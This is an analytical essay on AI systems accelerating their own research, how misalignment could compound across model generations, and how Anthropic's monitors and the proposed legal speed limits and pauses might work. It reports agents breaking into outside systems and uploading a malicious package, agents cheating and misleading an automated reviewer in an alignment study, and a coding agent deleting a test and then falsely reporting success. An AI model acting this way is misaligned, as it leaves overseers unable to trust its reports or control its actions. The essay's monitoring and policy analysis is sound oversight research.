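(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities) × (effect of AI capabilities on new discoveries) > 1

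Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The first elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If it were 0.4 in AI, the loop through better models would have to add more than 0.6 to bring the total above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the uplift engineers report. Over ten points, 15% compounds to about a fourfold gain and 9% to about 2.4-fold. By this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough, though they add that it has been getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon. The 9% figure also has all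 the problems of self-reported uplift.

It also leaves out improvements in research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn add these by assuming that their measurements on small problems carry over to frontier research. On that assumption, the loop would sustain itself in a fully automated laboratory across most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But if a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

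That is a serious problem for the naive extrapolation, because compounding may not become strong until people have largely left the process. A forecast therefore can't assume strong compounding to show that they will soon be able to leave. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. To get this result, they had to assume that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments. The results on *TASTE* make that assumption doubtful.

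### What could slow it down?

Even a model with excellent judgement would need chips to test its ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists fixed computing power as a major obstacle. It still found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. In its model, that is enough for an explosion once AI does all the research. Better judgement also eases the chip shortage, because a researcher who needs half as much chip time for each result can get twice as many results from the same chips.

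Time is harder to get around, because more chips allow more experiments at once but nobody can learn from a result before the experiment has finished. According to gw, outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months. If every successor needed a run like that, there could be only three or four generations a year, and the steps in the example above could not keep getting shorter after the second. AI could partly avoid this limit by improving a model after pre-training, or by predicting results without running the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested such predictions on 1,173 experiments. Models had closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

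These limits make an explosion within a year look unlikely, but they wouldn't prevent AI from building a successor without people, since that process could be slow. AI's lack of judgement is a bigger obstacle to that milestone than the limited supply of chips.

Human review is the remaining limit on speed, and the one Anthropic already notices most. Code review is backlogged, and Claude has helped employees produce far more ideas, tools and projects than Anthropic can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. People could speed this up by letting Claude choose, whether or not it chooses well. Unlike a chip shortage or a three-month training run, human review is a limit that a company can remove whenever it likes.

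## How could people lose control, and how does Anthropic keep watch?

Human review slows Anthropic down, but it is also how people find out that a model has done something they didn't want. Kaplan warned in 2025 that people might no longer know what AIs were doing. A year later, he wrote that uncertainty about alignment is why "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". People could lose control even if no model set out to harm them. The loss of control could begin with faults Claude already shows occasionally.

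### How a small fault could grow

In Anthropic's June report, Favaro and Clark worry that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Misbehaviour would become more frequent while people understood it less, until they lost control of the models. Favaro and Clark also think people might fail to build the tools needed to tell whether this was happening.

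In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the model kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

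A fault could pass from one model to the next. For example, Claude might write practice math problems for its successor and mark the answers, but be slightly too willing to accept a proof that skips the hard step. Training reinforces whatever scores highly, so the successor would learn that it can skip hard steps if the proof looks convincing. It would then let bigger gaps through when marking the next model's work.

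People would catch and fix the crude faults. Those that survived from model to model would then tend to be faults that looked fine to a reviewer, so people might well understand the remaining faults less even as the faults spread.

A toy formula shows how this connects to the amount of work people can review:

next model's fault rate = this model's fault rate × growth × (1 − share that people catch and fix)

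Suppose a fault would become 1.5 times as common with each new model if nobody intervened, but reviewers catch and fix 40% of cases. The fault then slowly dies out, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If Claude starts producing twice as much work, the same reviewers, working just as hard, can read only half as large a share of it, so they catch 20% of cases. The fault then becomes 20% more common with each model, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

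Nobody has measured either number for a real model. Growth could well be below 1, and faults would then fade on their own. Each new model is a separate network, and developers test it before release, so it doesn't simply copy its predecessor's habits. But this is less reassuring if the predecessor supplies much of the training data and does much of the grading.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each AI agent helps people align the next one. They argue that the plan could go wrong even if no agent schemes to sabotage the research, because the research might look compelling while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. If the research found no solution, people would at least know that it had failed, but with unnoticed errors they would be confident that the next model was aligned when it wasn't.

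They expect such errors because alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, many of them hard to supervise. Deciding whether a set of safety tests covers the dangers that matter is probably one of these. A computer can mark a speed test in minutes, but a question like that has no answer key, and a well-written wrong answer may persuade everyone who reads it.

### Why people can't review everything

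Even careful reviewers see less of the work than they used to. Wheatley explains that agents now pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so the person who made the original request may see only what the top agent reports back. Favaro and Clark quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Asking for approval more often doesn't solve this. By default, Claude Code asks users before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention over time. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But that is also why their attention fades. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous and an engineer approved 200 a day, she would see a dangerous one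 about every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

Anthropic responded with an "auto mode" in which classifiers, programs that sort actions into acceptable and risky, make many of these decisions. This may well be safer than relying on a tired person, and it is certainly safer than turning the requests off, which users could already do. It also leaves people less directly involved in the work.

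Claude's automatic code review is a similar step. It catches some bugs engineers miss, but an AI reviewer helps most when its blind spots differ from the author's. If a person and an AI each miss 20% of bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If two copies of one model miss the same 20%, the second copy catches nothing the first missed.

### Could the models fix it themselves?

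Favaro and Clark also describe a hopeful outcome in which models are aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find and carry out solutions to the alignment problem that people haven't reached. If the models couldn't find any, they might be wise enough to halt development. Favaro and Clark say that how alignment turns out in a world of self-improving AI is among the things they are least certain about.

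It is hard to rely on models to halt. A model prone to motivated reasoning is a poor judge of whether it should stop. If Claude refused to build a successor, people would have to work out whether the refusal was wise or a malfunction, and other companies' models might continue anyway.

Better evidence that models could do useful alignment research comes from the August 2026 study in which Chen and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one behaviour at a time. They practised on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each agent read the research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

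For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction *c* of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the agent had closed. They then combined the *n* benchmarks for a fault with a geometric mean:

overall score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₙ*)^(1/*n*)

If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero. So an agent couldn't score well by working only on the easiest test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

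For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains largely carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and to longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

The agents' victory over human researchers is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers each submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so included some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. This would also save money, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

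One smaller experiment came closer to a model aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

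All this supports the hopeful version for faults that people can already name and measure. In Favaro and Clark's darker scenario, people understand the faults poorly, and an agent can't improve a score that nobody knows how to calculate. Chen and colleagues similarly say that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback comes more easily. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their gains would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a frontier model would normally go through.

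Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. One of these agents, whose job was to reduce flattery, considered using training material that resembled a flattery test and planned how to defend this as a generic pattern. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating, and they note that the agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. Still, cheating while aligning another model is a small example of the kind of fault an AI might pass on to its successor.

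### What the monitors caught in August 2026

Nobody knows which version will prove right. Anthropic watches its agents as they work. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues argued that existing data might not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research was keeping up with its automation. Anthropic published some of the missing data in September, alongside its R&D Automation Index.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000 of them before the agent could go ahead. Anthropic also reported that its systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did in a session) each week, and that about 50 of those went to people.

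If one in 47,000 of a billion decisions was blocked, that makes about 21,000 blocked actions in August, or nearly 700 a day. Spread over 30,000 agents, a billion decisions is about 33,000 each, so an agent that worked all month would have had less than one action blocked on average.

People saw 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. Reading all of them at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time, so Anthropic has an understandable reason to filter them heavily. But the safety of the arrangement then depends mostly on whatever clears the rest, which is presumably software or another AI. If one in a thousand of the cleared transcripts contained a real problem, about 100 real problems a week would never reach a person, twice the number of transcripts that people see.

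### How much do the monitors miss?

A block rate is easy to misread as a measure of how often Claude misbehaves. Yang Chen, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, rightly warns that it is neither an error rate nor a rate of dangerous behaviour. Some blocked actions will have been harmless, and some harmful ones will have gone through. The number that matters most for control is

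harmful actions missed = harmful actions blocked × (1 − *r*) / *r*

where *r* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches. Anthropic's total of 21,000 blocks doesn't reveal *r*, or how many of the blocked actions were harmful. The table shows how much depends on these two unknowns. Its percentages are invented.

| Blocked actions that were really harmful | Harmful actions that the monitor catches | Harmful actions missed in the month |
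|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | About 110 |
| 100% | 95% | About 1,100 |
| 10% | 10% | About 19,000 |
| 100% | 10% | About 189,000 |

Every row would produce the same published figure of one in 47,000. A change in that figure is just as hard to interpret, because the block rate would fall if Claude behaved better or if the monitor became worse at spotting misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

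Anthropic, or the outside evaluators it plans to bring in, could learn more by checking a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. If they checked 141,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 47,000 allowed actions was harmful. At a minute each, the checks would take one person a little over a year, which a company of Anthropic's size can easily afford. Even with that result, the monitor could still be missing up to 21,000 harmful actions a month. They could also stage misbehaviour and count how often the monitor stops it. This would estimate *r* directly, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they had thought to stage.

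Research outside Anthropic suggests what monitoring might find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring was about as common. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new system, then said that the tests were converted.

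One session in 50 and one decision in 47,000 could reflect the same rate of bad decisions, because a session contains many decisions. The figures would match if each session had about 940 decisions and each bad session had one bad decision. They also measure different things. Engineers often delete tests for good reasons, so a monitor that judges one action at a time might reasonably allow the deletion in Zhang's example. The false report afterwards was the more serious fault, and to catch it a reviewer has to compare what the agent did with what it claimed.

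METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains more encouraging evidence. In 25 of its cases an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. At the time of the count, however, no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all the incidents if developers used it.

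According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons misuse didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging suspicious conversations for review. These filters look for dangerous requests from people, not misbehaving agents, but block rates for both have the same weakness, because they cover only the traffic that passes through the monitor.

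Anthropic can also miss evidence in records that it does keep. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside organisations' systems during one of the misconfigured security tests, and Anthropic found out only in August. The Next Web reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million for closer review to find the four affected evaluations, including this one. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment, so the delay doesn't show how well Anthropic monitors its own research agents. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in those seven months. Nothing suggests that the fault passed from one model to the next, but if it had, Anthropic could have trained several successors before anyone knew to check for it.

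## What do the leaders ask of governments and rival companies?

Anthropic's leaders increasingly want the whole industry to slow down. If companies developed models more slowly, they would have more time to find faults like the one behind the January intrusion before a successor picked them up. In June, the leaders asked for research into how a pause might work. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law that would let a government stop a company from training a model.

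### June: a pause with conditions

In the June report, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that alignment research and public institutions could catch up. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify.

This is a weak commitment, because it is only an expectation and the verification system doesn't exist yet. But a real pause would act on the feedback loop more directly than anything the leaders have proposed since, because there would be no new model to speed up work on the next one. A pause that covered only large training runs would still allow some progress, though, because researchers could keep using existing models to find better algorithms and apply them all as soon as it ended.

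Anthropic could also stop alone, and says it could do so immediately. It argues that this would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead and the wider public deliberation would still not happen. A lone pause can delay the frontier by at most roughly the company's lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead of its nearest rival and stopped for a year, the rival would catch up after four months and carry on, so the world's best models would arrive only about four months late. The argument is therefore good against stopping alone for years but poor against stopping for a few weeks.

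### Why it is hard to check that everyone has stopped

The June report says a pause would be harder than arms control. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and has one purpose, while a training run is far easier to hide and uses the same chips that a company needs to serve its customers. A company that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. If *G* is what a company gains by cheating undetected, *L* is what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *p* is the chance that they do, cheating doesn't pay when

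*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Inspectors need to catch more than half of the cheats if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. Heavy penalties therefore make up for mediocre inspection. But a company or country that expects a hidden lead in AI to be decisive would value the gain, *G*, so highly that hardly any inspection would be good enough.

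Anthropic thinks the problem can be solved, and cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can build a way to check on each other. But such systems took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that long. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a full day to say hello.

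### July: the employees' letter

On 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the missing tools. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. Of those 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total soon passed 1,200.

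They asked only that Washington support international work on the technology and rules people would need to control the speed of automated AI development. Their reason, which Anthropic had also given in June, was that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for preparation, not a change of pace. The letter would have had no immediate effect on the feedback loop, which probably helped it attract so many signatures from employees of rival companies.

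OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that AI might at some point speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The comparison fits if companies care mostly about being first. If they also fear the outcome of the race, each might be happy to slow down once it knew the others had, and good verification could then be enough without penalties.

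### September: three steps

In July the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, while in *We Must Pace the Frontier* Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, in three steps that need not come strictly in order.

First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. This would let companies trust one another's promises to slow down, though it wouldn't itself slow the loop in which AI systems train their successors. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

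Amodei isn't asking for a halt to training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, whereas current models are a "gold mine" for alignment research. He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His later proposals can be judged roughly by whether they would gain that time.

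OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had reached a similar view a few days earlier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) also counts Demis Hassabis among the supporters of the September call. Altman's support was limited, and too general to commit his company to much. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation.

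### November: the outline of a law

On 30 November, Amodei was more specific and outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

Parekh (2026) describes the essay's proposals in *AI*, a newsletter post. Companies would have to assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only before they sell it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could then block a release or an internal training run. Parekh calls this close to "a license to train" and the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

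The emphasis on internal models matters because a company can use a model it never releases to build the next one. The US government had already held up releases. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Controls on who may use a finished product do little to affect the feedback loop if the company's own researchers can keep using it. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process, to avoid what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions.

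The proposed speed limit is the measure that most precisely targets the loop of AI systems training their successors. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei wrote that this would "prevent it from accelerating out of control", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

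A rough calculation shows how well it might work. In the simplest runaway scenario, each model helps to build the next in half the time, and an endless series of models arrives within a year. A compulsory wait makes that impossible, because at any moment the pace depends on models that are at least 60 days old. But research doesn't stop during the wait, since the company can carry on with its previous model. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one, and the next model takes longer than the wait to build, then

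time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/*k*)

The table applies this to six successive models.

| Length of each wait | Delay if all research stopped during the waits | Delay if each model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the last | Delay if each model makes research twice as fast as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days | 180 days |
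| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days | 270 days |

An advantage of the wait is that it delays research little when a new model is only slightly better at research, and more when the loop is strong. But even with 90-day waits and models that each double the speed of research, the time gained over six models would be about nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Companies might also spend part of each wait on safety tests that they would have run anyway.

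So the better argument for the wait may be that it gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successor. If Claude had become too lenient about proofs that skip a step, evaluators would have two or three months to find out before it marked the next model's work. The rule would then need a definition of helping, because a company could assign the new model to "safety research" and learn a lot from the results about making models more capable.

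### Should the limits apply to chips or to models?

Amodei suggested two methods in September for the fifth principle, pacing. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or they could block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second method because it not only slows companies down but also rewards them for making models safer.

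Kaplan's post on 4 December gives another reason to prefer it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If he is right, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would allow increasingly capable models each year.

Small training runs are also easier to hide. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and if better algorithms cut the requirement to a third, about 11,000 chips are enough. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements, which rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. One such framework, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption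 that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. A reply to that post points out that Kaplan referred only to most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more computation.

Limiting capabilities requires a good way to measure them. Pachocki had proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone. AI systems could then improve their successors only as fast as oversight improved, as the leaders say they want. Kaplan welcomed the idea.

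Kaplan also saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, so a regulator could use it early. But loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much better at research. Broader measures such as AECI would detect this improvement, but their results depend heavily on the analysts' choices, as METR found at Anthropic. A company that stood to lose months of work would contest those choices.

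Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so inspectors could measure how a company divides up its chips as well as the size of its largest run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, with the chip-hours, the user and the model involved, and let auditors check the log. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut research on capabilities from 66% of its computing power to 20% and use about half of the total to serve customers.

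Under Redwood Research's formula for algorithmic progress, a cut from 66% to 20% would slow progress to about 58% of its former rate, if all that computing power had gone to experiments and AI's help to researchers stayed the same. That would nearly cancel a doubling of the rate. Companies could also keep earning money from their chips, so they should be somewhat less tempted to cheat than under a complete stop.

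Dean and Larsen concede that someone determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. With extra checks, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the total, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. They also think auditors could use the logs to verify a waiting period, since each entry would record which model did the work. The measurements Anthropic proposed in September already included how computing power is allocated. None of these methods would find a cluster that a company or government keeps secret, so the difficulty of verification is a stronger objection to a treaty with China than to a law for a handful of American companies.

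### What if China keeps going?

China is also the main reason Amodei rejects a full pause. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and concludes that stopping is infeasible and undesirable. Critics can ask why the same argument doesn't also rule out a slowdown.

Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants to keep export controls on chips and supports three bills meant to tighten them. He also wants talks with Beijing on safety, and praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

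Whether this works depends on how far ahead American companies are. If a slowdown sets them back nine months, a one-year lead would survive it, but a six-month lead would not unless export controls slowed China too. The two parts of the reply are also in tension, because Amodei wants China's help to verify limits while denying it the chips it wants. The United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar during the Cold War, but, as Anthropic noted, building the trust took decades.

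### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, has been the most prominent opponent. He accused the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of the dangers, was "orchestrated". He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

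Sacks also asked, more practically, why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) treats this question as decisive, but the companies want the government to bind their rivals, which is different from asking for permission. The question is a valid objection to any company that uses its rivals as an excuse for doing nothing.

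The request also raises an antitrust problem, because companies that agree to limit how fast they improve their products are behaving much like a cartel. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) highlights a demand that they "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended". The objection applies to the coordination between companies that Amodei proposed in September, but much less to his November outline, because a law that imposes the same wait on each company separately doesn't require competitors to agree.

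Two other parts of the outline are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Companies that want to control their regulation usually ask for one weak national law that overrides stricter local ones, and for protection from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not shield a company from liability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system, whereas Amodei wants both. Amodei's position is stronger for the worst risks, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

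The suspicion has some basis, though, because a licensing agency would need experts, and many of them would come from the companies it regulates. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but also doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Too weak to matter?

Other critics agree with Amodei about the danger but think he asks for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 km/h to 50 isn't enough and the driver has to stop. When he saw that Anthropic's own voluntary wait would last only 14 days, he changed the reduced speed in his comparison from 50 km/h to about 85.

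The table above largely supports him on the 14 days, which would gain a few weeks over six models. The proposed legal wait is four to six times as long, and the law would also include a power to stop training. Amodei responds to calls for a stop by saying that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz observes that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The disagreement is therefore more about whether careful engineering can make the risk small than about the length of a wait, since even 90 days would only postpone the problem if engineering can't do that.

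OpenAI's alternative is weaker still as a constraint. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Parekh notes that the essay includes no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because the principle is real, but a limit that each company sets and enforces for itself won't reassure its rivals.

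### What has Washington done?

So far, the Trump administration has preferred promises to laws. On 29 September, Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Six firms signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

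Amodei points out that the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Audits could make a later slowdown easier to verify. But the accord's message is to press ahead, which does nothing to slow the loop. Sacks also dismissed the November outline as "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

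Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, which would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. States can pass their own laws without either, and Amodei says his principles are meant for states and other countries too. He would like to see existing laws in California and New York strengthened. A state could require companies under its jurisdiction to assess risks or observe a waiting period, but it couldn't negotiate a slowdown with China.

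## What do Anthropic's own rules require as AI speeds up its research?

Until a legislature passes something like Amodei's speed limit, the most specific limits on how Anthropic uses AI to build AI are in its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules that links what its models can do to the precautions it takes. Since 2024 the RSP has had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and by the autumn of 2026 well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Crossing it would require the company to open its risk assessments to outside review, but in most circumstances wouldn't require it to stop.

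### How the promise to pause went away

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

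That version had no separate threshold for AI research. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company added one in October 2024, with version 2.0, because AI that significantly advanced AI development might create new risks faster than anyone could evaluate them. Version 2.0 also put the burden on Anthropic to make a case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds.

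In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold in two. The lower one, called AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could fully automate entry-level research work. The higher one applied to a model that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to document how a model pursuing its own goals might do harm and what the company had done to prevent it. Anthropic revised its security standard that May in version 2.2, and explained that the main danger at the lower threshold was a model sabotaging the company from inside, rather than theft of the model.

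Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* generally required the company to have the safeguards known as ASL-3 in place before it could deploy, or even store, a model that had crossed a threshold. Separate provisions applied when the company couldn't put them in place immediately.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It nevertheless published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The company had practised the year before with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which put the risk from its summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

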